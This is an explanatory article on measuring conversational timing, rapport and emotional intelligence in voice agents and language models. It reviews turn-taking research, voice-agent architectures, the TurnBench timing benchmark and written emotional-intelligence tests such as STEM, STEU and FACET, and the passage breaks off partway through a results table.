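# Measuring rapport and social timing in voice agents and robots

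## Turn-taking, rapport and the agents being tested

A voice agent is an AI system that people talk with aloud. Some agents have only a voice, on a phone line or in an app. Others also have an animated face or a robot's body, and a few take part in conversations among several people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation.

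A voice agent or robot can get every fact right and still be a poor partner in conversation. It may cut people off while they think, take so long to reply that the silence sounds like a refusal, or joke during a quarrel. To measure such failures, researchers first have to define good behaviour, and for that they draw on two older fields that study people: conversation analysis, which closely examines recordings of everyday talk, and the social psychology of rapport.

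### Sharing the floor

The floor is the right to speak at a given moment. People take it, hold it and give it up many times a minute, almost always without saying so. In an invented example, Ana says to Ben, "I could cook on Friday, but", and falls silent for half a second while she thinks. This silence is a *pause* because it falls within her turn. She goes on, "I'd have to shop on Thursday", and Ben murmurs "mhm" under her last words. His "mhm" is a *backchannel*, a short signal from a listener who isn't trying to take the floor, and Ana keeps talking. She asks, "Would you be home by seven?" and gives up the floor, which is the *end of her turn*. The fifth of a second of silence that follows is a *gap* because it falls between two speakers' turns. Ben answers, "I should be, unless the train gets stuck at", but Ana says, "You always say that", and he stops. This is an *interruption* because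 Ana took the floor in the middle of Ben's turn.

The standard account of how people take turns in conversation comes from *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), which is based on audio recordings of natural conversations. Speakers build turns out of units (a word, phrase, clause or sentence), and listeners can tell roughly where the current unit will end. Each point where a unit could be complete is a "transition-relevance place", where the turn may pass to someone else. If the speaker has picked someone, for example by asking them a question, that person must speak. If not, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may continue, and the same rules apply at the next transition-relevance place.

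One consequence is that the classification of a silence can change until someone speaks. In one of their recordings, a man asks what people call the dogs that pull sleighs. After half a second with no answer, he supplies "sledge dogs" himself. The silence began as a gap and became a pause when he spoke again. Listeners could not have told which it was from the silence alone, and this ambiguity causes much of the trouble with voice agents.

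In a conversation between two people, whoever is not speaking can let a chance to speak pass and still be sure of getting the next turn eventually. With three people, as Sacks and colleagues point out, someone else may take that turn, so a person who wants to speak has to start at the first possible point. With four, the conversation can split into two. An agent that waits for a clear silence might do well with one user but rarely get to speak in a group.

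### Why listeners have to predict

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared conversations in ten languages, from small indigenous communities to major world languages. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept silences short. The study measured the gap between yes/no questions and their answers. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives the overall mean as 208 milliseconds (ms), with Japanese speakers fastest at about 7 ms and Danish speakers slowest at about 469 ms. Signers also typically leave a gap of 200 ms, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*.

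The 200 ms figure is a convention, and measured averages vary widely. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later investigation of 24 languages that found an average of only 59 ms, while *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 ms between question and answer among speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. The studies used different methods, so their averages are not strictly comparable, but an agent with a fixed response delay will seem pushy to some people and slow to others.

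The usual 200 ms gap between turns is surprising because speech takes much longer to prepare. Levinson and Torreira (2015) collected the laboratory figures in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. A person who sees a picture needs about 600 ms to start naming it: 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 205 to retrieve its sounds and divide them into syllables, and 145 to prepare the articulation. Starting a sentence about a simple scene takes about 1,500 ms. If listeners waited for the other person to finish before planning a reply, the gap would be at least three times its usual length. They must therefore start planning while the other person is still talking and predict when the turn will end.

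Critics had objected that 41 to 45% of the intervals between speakers last longer than 200 ms, which could leave time for the next speaker to simply react to silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that such a reaction would take about 550 ms. Listeners need about 200 ms to recognise a silence, because consonants such as *p* and *t* contain silences nearly that long, and another 350 ms to choose between even two ready-made responses. Since 70 to 82% of turn changes happen within 500 ms, reaction to silence can account for a minority of cases at most.

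Listeners seem to use both the words and the melody of speech to predict when a turn will end. In one Dutch experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe, people pressed a button when they expected a question to end. With normal final intonation, they pressed about 100 ms after the end. When the experimenters cut the recording at a point where the grammar was complete but the closing intonation was missing, people pressed about 400 ms after the end, apparently in reaction to the silence, which is the cue many voice agents always use.

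Later work mostly supports the prediction account. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, reviews experiments in which people answered quiz questions about 300 ms sooner when the decisive clue came early in the question, so they were evidently planning while they listened. But Levinson and Torreira's further claim that people start planning as soon as they can looks too strong. In a picture-description task, speakers usually put off planning until their partner had nearly finished, perhaps because holding a prepared sentence in mind is tiring.

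Short overlaps are normal in conversation, which matters when scoring an agent. In about 38 hours of English telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found that both people spoke at once only 3.8% of the time, but 30% of changes of speaker involved some overlap, most often of about a tenth of a second. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. An agent that stops talking whenever the user makes a sound will therefore stop repeatedly for responses such as "mhm".

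Gaps of 700 ms or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome replies, and listeners can interpret them that way. One recorded caller asked whether the other person would be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answered his own question with "Probably not." A slow agent presumably also risks seeming reluctant when it is only computing its reply.

### Rapport

Rapport is the quality of connection between people in an interaction. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) split it into three components in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, and later researchers have generally kept them. *Mutual attention* is each party's focus on the other. *Positivity* is friendliness and warmth. *Coordination* is the sense of being in step, with smooth and predictable exchanges.

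Attention, warmth and coordination often occur together, but one can be present without another. Teenage boys trading insults pay close attention to each other without any warmth. People who eagerly compete to tell a newcomer the same funny story are warm but badly coordinated. Old friends in a heated argument coordinate well, though they are not warm at that moment. Pedestrians weaving through a busy crossing coordinate while paying hardly any attention to one another.

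On this account, rapport exists only between people and is not a trait of any individual, although some people are better at producing it. A score that a judge assigns to an agent's lines alone, with no partner responding, therefore measures something other than rapport.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that people judge rapport differently as they get to know each other. In a first meeting, people expect some awkwardness and judge rapport mainly by attention and warmth. Later they expect things to run smoothly, so mistimed exchanges and awkward silences count for more. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal argued this from theories of how relationships develop and did not measure it directly. If they are right, a single ten-minute session with an agent mostly tests warmth. They noted that a person can create a sense of rapport by showing interest and friendliness without feeling either,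 but that coordination is harder to fake because it depends on following the other person's perspective.

Coordination also links rapport to timing. Meyer cites a study of informal conversations in which faster replies correlated with stronger feelings of connection and more enjoyment. This may be because people who already get on answer each other faster.

### Three designs of voice agent

The oldest of the current designs is the cascade, a chain of models. A speech recogniser transcribes the user, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The first version of ChatGPT Voice worked this way. None of the three models decides when to speak, so a separate detector usually does. Traditionally, the detector treats the user's turn as over after about 300 ms of silence, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

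By the time the silence threshold is reached, the agent has already missed the typical human gap, and the language model has yet to start work. A shorter threshold would cut off more people who are only pausing. No setting avoids the problem, because silences within one speaker's talk are on average about 140 ms longer than the gaps between speakers, as Levinson and Torreira report. That difference is expected under the turn-taking rules of Sacks and colleagues, since a speaker who has reached a possible end carries on only if nobody else starts. *DuplexCascade* (2026) lists further weaknesses of such chains, including missed backchannels and poor handling of interruptions by the user.

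A turn-based audio model replaces the chain with one model that takes in sound and produces sound. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was an example. Such a model loses less of the user's tone and pacing and answers faster, but it still depends on a detector to trigger its reply. Justin Uberti and Zahan Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that the agent cuts the user off if the detector guesses too early and seems sluggish if it guesses too late. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) finds that most end-to-end speech models still rely on an added module for turn-taking decisions.

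*TurnBench*, a timing benchmark by Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues that the voice company Sesame released in August 2026, shows a tradeoff between catching the ends of users' turns and ignoring pauses within them. One OpenAI detector, which uses voice activity, caught 95.5% of real turn ends but also mistook 52.5% of mid-turn pauses for ends. OpenAI's alternative, which also considers what the user has said, made that mistake in only 1.8% of pauses but caught just 30.3% of the ends.

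A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, compares it to a telephone and older designs to a walkie-talkie. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, was an early example in 2024. The best known is GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026 and which now runs ChatGPT Voice. GPT-Live has no separate turn detector in the audio path. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, it hands the task to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch), continues the conversation, and adds the result when it arrives.

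Raters in OpenAI's own comparisons preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-tutoring company Speak saw almost 80% fewer interruptions of its learners than with earlier turn-based systems. Such a reduction would be useful where learners hesitate a lot, but the announcement doesn't explain how Speak counted interruptions.

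Full-duplex models also have timing faults. Eskimez and colleagues scored two of them on turn ends, Google's Gemini 3.1 Live and Moshi, but not GPT-Live. Both rarely spoke during pauses, but they also missed many chances to take a turn. Gemini responded to 65.7% of turn ends, with a typical delay of 1.2 seconds, and Moshi responded to only 23.3%. Lu and colleagues find a general gap between what full-duplex architectures could do and what they are observed to do, which they attribute to the narrow range of interactions in training and evaluation.

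The label "full-duplex" is a poor guide to how an agent handles pauses, so this has to be tested by pausing during a conversation with it. *Instruct-FD* (2026) applies the label both to systems that depend on an external detector and to models like Moshi that make turn-taking decisions themselves. *DuplexCascade* splits long turns into very short ones so that a cascaded pipeline can listen and speak at the same time.

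ChatGPT's screen and part of its analytics still require separate messages, so a server infers whose turn it was from partial transcripts and timing, and revises its guess as more speech comes in. Uberti and Malkani note that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily become its own message. Timing scores based on such a transcript, instead of the audio, therefore depend on how the system assigned turns and divided speech into messages.

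### What a face or body adds

People can time their turns very well without seeing each other. Levinson and Torreira report that turn changes are quicker on the telephone than face to face. Sight still helps. In the ten-language comparison, people answered faster when the questioner was looking at them, and answers that included a nod or a head shake came faster than answers by voice alone. A listener can also nod to show attention silently, so an agent with a head can give a backchannel without talking over the speaker.

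Vision helps an agent more in groups, where a glance often picks the next speaker. Wording can also show who should speak next. In one transcript from Sacks and colleagues, a man called Sy asks about *Death of a Salesman*, and Jim says he did not see it. Sy's "Never seen it?" is plainly still for Jim, while his "Ever seen it?" is for Jay, who answers. But if a speaker looks at Jay and says "And you?", an agent with only a microphone has to guess who was meant. GPT-Live launched without video, so it has this limitation. A robot with cameras can follow the glance, but it can also go wrong in a new way, since people may take the robot's own gaze as an invitation to speak.

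### The skills as behaviour

"Social intelligence" is too vague to score. Three narrower skills can be put in terms of things an observer could see or hear.

*Reading a group* means working out who is addressing whom, who keeps trying to speak and failing, and whether one conversation has split into two, and then acting on that. For example, an agent that reads the group stays quiet when a question is meant for someone else. If it answers anyway, it has only part of the skill, even if it can describe the situation correctly when asked.

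*Defusing tension* has worked when people then lower their voices and go back to answering each other's points. A quarrel that ends because one person gave up does not count. Counts of interruptions or overlapping speech can mislead, because both can be as high in friendly collaboration as in an argument. Eskimez and colleagues recorded voice actors in six kinds of conversation and found 2.48 interruptions a minute in arguments but 2.64 in collaborative problem-solving, which also had more overlapping speech.

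*Timing an intervention* means speaking within the acceptable window, the part of a conversation when a participant would have welcomed that contribution. The window depends on the content. A warning about a wrong dose may be welcome mid-sentence and useless ten seconds later, while a suggestion about lunch can wait until the end of a turn or topic.

Whether we can trust a test of these skills depends partly on its reliability and construct validity. *Reliability* is whether repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. Three annotators labelled every conversation in *TurnBench*, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is strong for events this hard to label. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability it is named for. For example, a count of interruptions would be a bad measure of anger even if annotators agreed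 on every interruption.

A test has *ecological validity* if its results hold under the conditions in which people use the agent. *TurnBench* uses pairs of English speakers in separate soundproof booths, and it warns that scores may not carry over to noisy rooms. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that real users are more ambiguous, talk for longer and push harder than the scripted prompts in safety tests that use synthetic speech.

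## Written tests of emotional intelligence

The easiest way to check an agent's social skill is to give its language model a written test. Psychologists developed such tests long before chatbots, because people's ratings of their own emotional skills mostly reflect their self-image. An *ability test* consists of problems with scored answers, like an exam, so researchers can compare a model's score with human scores on the same questions. All the tests in this section are static, meaning that their content doesn't change in response to the test-taker's answers.

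### How ability tests work

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), by the psychologists John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso. They divide emotional intelligence into four "branches". *Perceiving* emotions means recognising them in faces, voices and posture, and in oneself. *Using* emotions means taking feelings into account when thinking and solving problems. *Understanding* them means knowing what causes them and how they tend to develop. *Managing* them covers both one's own feelings and other people's. The test has two tasks for each branch, as *Do People with Schizophrenia Lack Emotional Intelligence?* describes. It has 141 items and takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students*. In one task, people rate how strongly pictured faces show various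 emotions.

Two later tests, which Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts published in 2008, use only short written scenes and are therefore easy to give to a language model. Most of the 42 items in the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) describe an event and ask which of five emotions the person most likely feels. The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) has 44 scenes in which someone faces an unpleasant situation, and asks which of four actions would help most. Here is an invented item in the style of the STEM:

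Dana's flatmate comes home after failing her driving test for the third time. She says "I'm fine" and goes straight to her room. What would be the most effective thing for Dana to do?

- (a) Leave her alone until she comes out.
- (b) Knock and ask whether she would like company.
- (c) Tell her that plenty of people fail three times.
- (d) Offer to find her a better instructor.

Most people would probably rule out (d), but it is hard to say what makes (b) better than (a). The test's designers need an answer key, and different methods can produce different keys. For a *consensus* key, they give the item to a large sample and credit each answer with the share of people who chose it. If 55% pick (b) and 30% pick (a), (b) earns 0.55 points and (a) earns 0.30. For an *expert* key, they ask a panel of experts. If 12 out of 20 psychologists prefer (a), (a) is scored as the best answer and knocking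 on the door is scored as a mistake.

The MSCEIT has two scoring keys, one from 5,000 members of the public and one from 21 emotion researchers. The STEM takes its key from experts and marks each answer right or wrong. The STEU takes its answers from appraisal theory, which holds that each emotion follows from a particular way of judging an event. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the correct answer is relief.

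The two MSCEIT keys mostly agree. *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes* reports a correlation above 0.90 between total scores under the two keys, and correlations between 0.76 and 0.91 for the separate branches. But experts and the public could make the same mistakes, and someone who notices what most people miss gets no credit for it under a consensus key. In *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014) found that for most items, the people most likely to choose the "most correct" answer were not the ones with the most ability.

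The test's creators have since moved away from such keys. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) argues for "veridical" scoring, which aims at what is actually true of emotions, over expert consensus or any single theory. The choice of scoring matters even more for language models, which learn by predicting what people write and so may be good at finding the conventional answer whether or not it is the wisest.

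### Language models take the tests

In 2024 the best language models still seemed to lag behind people. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 400 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, designed so that familiar patterns would mislead. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "full", so a student who gets an F should feel proud. Half the questions ask what someone feels and why, and the other half ask what to do or say. For the second half, four of the researchers each divided one point among the options in quarter-point steps, and the option with the highest average became the correct answer. Their agreement was high, at 0.85 out of a possible 1.

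GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got about 60% of the English understanding questions and 76% of the application questions right. It scored below the average human in a small comparison in which 48 people answered 30 questions each. In one question that shows a typical error, a friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. The answer marked correct is for Peter to joke back. The models had him apologise and promise to improve, which might suit a manager's complaint but not a friend's teasing.

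A year later, a comparison using different tests had the opposite result. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five established tests to six models then in wide use: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The tests were the STEM, the STEU, a test of blended emotions and two workplace tests, one on regulating one's own feelings and one on managing other people's. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with a human average of 56% in the studies that first validated the tests. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. As a group, the models beat the human average on all five tests.

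The size of the models' lead depends on which people they are compared with. The 56% for humans comes largely from students, including 112 Australian undergraduates for the STEM. Schlegel and colleagues also gave the same test of managing other people's feelings to 97 online participants from the United States and Britain, who averaged 54%, compared with 45% in the original sample. The models scored 75%, so they are still well ahead of the online participants, but the lead shrinks from 30 points to 21.

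That second part tested whether ChatGPT-4 could write such tests in addition to taking them. The model wrote 105 new scenes with answer options and a key. Other people compared the new scenes with the originals and judged 88% not very similar to any original, so the model had done more than paraphrase. Then 467 people took both an original test and its model-written counterpart. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.46, which is moderate for two versions of the same test.

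The two sets of tests were equally hard overall, with people getting 62% right on the originals and 63% on the new ones. This is partly because large differences cancelled out. People scored 93% on the model-written STEM, against 69% on a short form of the original, but only 47% on the model-written test of blended emotions, against 68% on the original. The model-written STEM was so easy that it can hardly distinguish skilled people from unskilled ones.

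Each participant also took a second established test of the same kind of skill, and scores on the two human-written tests correlated at only 0.32 on average. Tests meant to measure emotional intelligence therefore rank people rather differently, so a model's high score on one is weak evidence of how it would score on a test built another way.

### FACET: naming emotions and replying to them

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test (FACET), which lets researchers compare what models know about emotions with how they respond to someone who is upset. The test has 480 items in both Chinese and English. Lv, Chen and colleagues gave it to nine leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several Chinese models.

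Of the 480 items, 300 have fixed answers and are scored for accuracy. Two of the tasks cover perception. Speakers describe their feelings fairly openly in the easier task and hide them behind sarcasm or politeness in the harder one. For example, Mary catches her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. When he denies it, she says that he and his ex are chatting so happily that perhaps she should leave them to it. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger. Three more tasks cover what FACET calls cognition: predicting how someone will feel, choosing the best response to a social dilemma, and rating the severity of a suicidal crisis on a five-point scale.

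The models scored lowest on naming hidden emotions, with best scores of 57.6% in Chinese and 38.3% in English. The scoring probably accounts for some of this, because models had to choose from 62 labels, including anger, annoyance, irritability, resentment, aversion and dissatisfaction, and only an exact match counted. Psychologists picked the labels partly for their relevance to Chinese, which may help explain the lower English scores.

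In the other items, the model replies to a message from someone in distress. A judge compares two models' replies on one of five qualities: matching the user's tone, showing understanding, drawing out deeper feelings, helping the user cope, and sounding natural. The results are reported as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain points by winning, and more for beating strong opponents, though the software used a related method called TrueSkill and gave more credit for clear wins than for narrow ones. The ratings rank the models against each other but do not show whether any of them is good.

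The table gives each model's overall accuracy and overall rating for replies, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Replies, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Replies, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% (1) | 1,088 (3) | 57.4% (1) | 1,041 (7) |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% (2) | 825 (9) | 53.8% (2) | 949 (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% (3) | 994 (7) | 53.4% (3) | 1,079 (6) |
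| Grok 4 | 57.5% (4) | 975 (8) | 47.1% (5) | 1,089 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% (5) | 1,054 (4) | 44.0% (7) | 1,164 (2) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% (6) | 1,252 (1) | 49.7% (4) | 1,080 (5) |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% (7) | 1,214 (2) | 46.9% (6) | 1,263 (1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1% (8) | 996 (6) | 39.8% (9) | 891 (9) |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% (9) | 997 (5) | 43.7% (8) | 1,150 (3) |

GPT-5 came second in accuracy in Chinese but last in reply ratings. Kimi K2 wrote the best-rated English replies with below-average accuracy. One case shows how a model can rank high in accuracy but low in reply ratings. A woman took a day off to cook an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home at ten without a gift, even though he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply pointed out that contrast, which is what makes the story painful. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings,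 then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

A rank correlation shows whether such cases form a pattern. It ranges from 1, when two rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For these nine models, the sum of *d*² is 156 in Chinese and 158 in English, which gives correlations of −0.30 and −0.32.

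The data show no reliable relation between how much a model knows about emotions and how well it replies. With only nine models, the correlation would have to be around 0.7 in either direction before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a modest relation is still possible. These figures do not show that knowing more about emotions makes a model worse at replying, but they do rule out using the accuracy ranking as a substitute for the ranking of replies.

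The reliability of the reply ratings depends on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the nine models being rated. Lv and colleagues compared several candidate judges with three human psychologists on 75 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly more overall (0.67 against Gemini's 0.64), but the researchers gave priority to agreement about which replies sounded natural, where Gemini did better (0.57 against 0.43). They hid the models' names and had each pair judged in both orders. Gemini could still have preferred its own style, but any such preference was too weak to lift it above third place in Chinese or seventh in English.

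The marking instructions may have mattered more than the judge's identity. They required Gemini to mark down stock phrases and long replies, with penalties starting at 300 words in English. GPT-5's English results show how this can affect an overall rating. It came second of the nine at helping the user cope but last at sounding natural. An instruction to keep replies short and avoid lists might have raised its rank considerably without any change in its knowledge. But penalizing long, list-like replies makes sense for a voice agent, because people in distress don't want to hear a bulleted list read aloud.

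Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested on FACET, also generated most of its pool of over 800 draft items, which psychologists then rewrote and cut down. The researchers speak of "interaction", but each model wrote a single reply to a single message. The user never answers, so a reply that sounds caring but would have annoyed that user loses no points.

Other tests are designed to be closer to conversation. According to Lv and colleagues, EQ-Bench began in 2023 as a test of how well models judge emotions and their intensity in a written scene. In its third version, from 2025, models take part in role-plays of several turns, such as a relationship conflict or a workplace mediation.

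### What the written format leaves out

The Dana item is useful for seeing what even a perfect score would leave open.

People who can pick the best response on a written test often don't act on it, because they are tired, hurt or busy. Schlegel and colleagues argue that AI has an advantage because it can perform at its best in every interaction. GPT-5's results on FACET count against this, because its accuracy did not carry over into its replies. Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback rewards safe, formulaic sympathy.

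A model's score can also change with what it remembers about the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the STEU to 15 models, with and without a user profile in memory. The questions were about other people, so the profile was irrelevant, but accuracy still changed significantly in 11 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% with no profile, 80% when the user was rich and well connected, and 77% when the user was disadvantaged. Llama 3.2 90B scored 85%, 65% and 62% in the same three conditions. A test without a profile may therefore overstate how well a voice agent that remembers its users would perform.

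A written test also has no time pressure. A model can take as long as it needs to choose among Dana's options, while a voice agent has a fraction of a second before the listener starts to read meaning into its silence. In systems such as GPT-Live, which pass harder questions to a second model, the second model may be the one with the excellent test score, while the first has to say something in the meantime. Extra thinking time does not always help with questions of this kind, though. When Sabour and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, scores barely improved and sometimes fell. Those models predate current reasoning systems, so the result may no longer hold.

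Written test items describe the relevant cues, so the test-taker doesn't have to notice them. The sentence "She says 'I'm fine' and goes straight to her room" gives only two details out of everything Dana could see and hear, and their position in the text marks them as important. Some tests also include details that no observer could know. In one scene from the test of blended emotions, Rachel's heart beats faster at a concert and she wishes the moment would last forever. An agent in a real conversation has to pick out the relevant signals itself, including how "I'm fine" sounded. Hearing emotion in a voice is a separate skill with its own tests.

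Written tests also provide nobody to build rapport with. Dana's flatmate never responds to anything she tries. Handling feelings well often means noticing that the first attempt went badly and trying something else, which a single answer cannot show. It also depends on the relationship. *The Behavioral Level of Emotional Intelligence and Its Measurement* describes a study of 85 senior bank executives who each had a coach. Their emotional and social competencies predicted their effectiveness as leaders more strongly when they had a good relationship with the coach. The tests cover group interaction even less. Some *EmoBench* scenes involve three people, but the model only reads about them and never has to work out whom a remark is meant for or whether to stay quiet.

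The answer keys can also be disputed. In one FACET item, you are the best man at a wedding and have seen the groom being unfaithful at his bachelor party, though you don't know what he and the bride have agreed. The day before the wedding, the bride asks whether you noticed anything. The keyed answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Many thoughtful people would tell her to ask the groom, a listed option that scores nothing, and others would think that a close friend owes her the truth. Even when an item looks simple, the right answer can depend on who is involved. Fang and colleagues asked nine annotators whether the right answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, and dropped nine of the 42 STEU items and nine of the 44 STEM items that the annotators had flagged.

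Culture adds to this problem. Schlegel and colleagues used five tests from Australia and Switzerland, and caution that a response that is right there may be wrong elsewhere. In some places, it is kind to leave a humiliated person alone, so option (a) would be the obvious answer.

Finally, the models may have seen the questions before. The full STEM and STEU have been online for years and could easily be in the training data. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole result. The workplace test of regulating one's own feelings is under copyright, and Schlegel and colleagues could not print its items. The models scored 86% on it, their best result on any of the five tests. They led the human sample by 30 points on that test, but by only 18 on the STEU. Copyright doesn't guarantee that a text stayed out of the training data, but if memorised answers were the main cause, the lead should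 have been larger on the public tests.

### Whether scores predict behaviour

Some of these gaps would matter less if people with high scores reliably handled real situations better. A test can leave a lot out and still predict well, as an eyesight test does for some parts of driving. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, provide surprisingly little evidence on whether high scorers do handle real situations better.

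The clearest figures concern school performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Academic Performance* (Sánchez-Álvarez, Berrios Martos and Extremera, 2020) combined 44 articles covering almost 20,000 secondary-school pupils. The average association between emotional intelligence and academic performance was 0.31 for ability tests and 0.24 for pupils' ratings of themselves. An association of 0.31 accounts for roughly a tenth of the differences in performance between pupils. Academic performance is also measured partly by tests, so the association is weak evidence of how pupils treat each other.

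Meta-analyses of workplace research come closer, but they seldom involve anyone watching a conversation. Doǧru (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationships Between Emotional Intelligence and Employee Outcomes*, separates ability tests from self-report and covers outcomes such as job performance, job satisfaction and stress. The most relevant question is whether leaders who do well on ability tests also get better ratings from other people. *Emotional Intelligence and Transformational Leadership*, which set out to update the evidence on this inspirational style of leadership, notes that an earlier meta-analysis had found only four studies that addressed this question. Individual studies point in the expected direction. Schlegel and colleagues cite one in which people who knew more about emotions and how to regulate them came across as warmer and more competent during conflicts at work.

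Even a strong correlation in people might not carry over to language models. People learn about emotions largely by dealing with other people, so those who know more have usually had more practice, and a test of knowledge indirectly measures that practice. A model can pick up the same knowledge from novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks without ever having had to calm anyone down, so its score is much weaker evidence of anything beyond that knowledge.

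The best defence of written tests is that they check for knowledge an agent needs, even though that knowledge is not sufficient for emotional intelligence. Schlegel and colleagues describe accurate reasoning about emotions as a prerequisite for an emotionally intelligent agent. An agent that predicts people will enjoy being ignored will fail however good its timing and tone of voice, and a written test can reveal this more easily than a live trial.

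FACET doesn't refute this, although Kimi K2's results might seem to. All nine models knew a good deal about emotions, and they may all have known enough that more knowledge would no longer help. Refuting the claim would take a model that knew almost nothing about emotions and still replied well. But the results do make the defence less useful in practice, because nobody has shown how much knowledge is necessary. If a model can have 47% accuracy and still give the best English replies in the field, a middling score is only weak evidence that a model will reply badly.

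The claim is most convincing for specific knowledge with serious consequences. On FACET's crisis items, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level of risk in 77% of the Chinese cases and GLM-4.5 in only 34%. Many models also overestimated the risk to some users, such as one who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. An agent that does this may urge someone who only wanted to complain to call a crisis line, while one that underestimates the risk may keep chatting with someone who needs urgent help.

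## Timing scored against recorded conversations

Written tests don't cover whether to speak now or wait, the decision a voice agent makes most often. The simplest way to test it is to play recorded speech to a system, log when it reacts, and compare that timing with what the people in the recording did. These tests are easy to repeat because every system gets the same audio and software does the scoring.

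### How TurnBench works

Eskimez and colleagues hired 106 voice actors for *TurnBench* and, where possible, paired them with people they already knew. The 53 pairs recorded 154 dialogues of about 12 minutes each, 30 hours in all. Each dialogue is one of six types: casual talk, a practical task, instruction, joint problem-solving, argument or storytelling. A short warm-up settled the type and opening topic, and nobody told the actors how often to interrupt or say "mhm". Each actor has a separate audio track, so the voices stay distinct when they overlap.

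Three annotators gave each stretch of sound one of 17 labels, which the scoring software merges into seven. A label enters the answer key only if at least two annotators chose it and placed its start and end within 200 ms of each other. About 86% of the labels pass. Most of the rest are for overlapping remarks where the annotators disagreed about whether the speaker had taken the floor. Overall agreement was strong (a kappa of 0.78), but the software skips the disputed moments, which probably makes the test easier than real conversation.

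In the *end-of-turn* task, a system lists the moments when a speaker seems to have finished a turn. The recordings contain 8,197 real ends of turns and 4,254 pauses after which the same person kept talking. The system gets credit for a turn if it lists a moment between 0.25 seconds before the turn's end and 3 seconds after it. A moment listed during one of the pauses is a false alarm, and several in the same pause count as one false alarm. Moments listed at any other time don't affect the score.

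In the *interruption* task, the system has to detect when a listener takes the floor mid-turn, which an agent must do to know when to stop talking. The scoring window is the same. The task includes 1,151 real interruptions, along with 17,511 backchannels and noises that should not trigger a detection. Failed attempts to interrupt are not scored, because nobody can tell them from successful ones at the first syllable.

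*Recall* is the share of real events that a system detects. The *false-positive rate* is the share of pauses, or of backchannels and noises, that wrongly trigger it. Ranking by recall alone would favor a system that reacts to everything, so the leaderboard ranks any system with a false-positive rate over 15% after all the others.

### What the detectors catch

The table shows five of the 14 systems that Eskimez and colleagues tested. A negative delay means the system typically reacted before the turn ended.

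| System | Turn ends caught | Pauses mistaken for ends | Median delay | Interruptions caught | Backchannels and noises mistaken for interruptions | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Activity Projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms | 94.5% | 10.7% | 994 ms |
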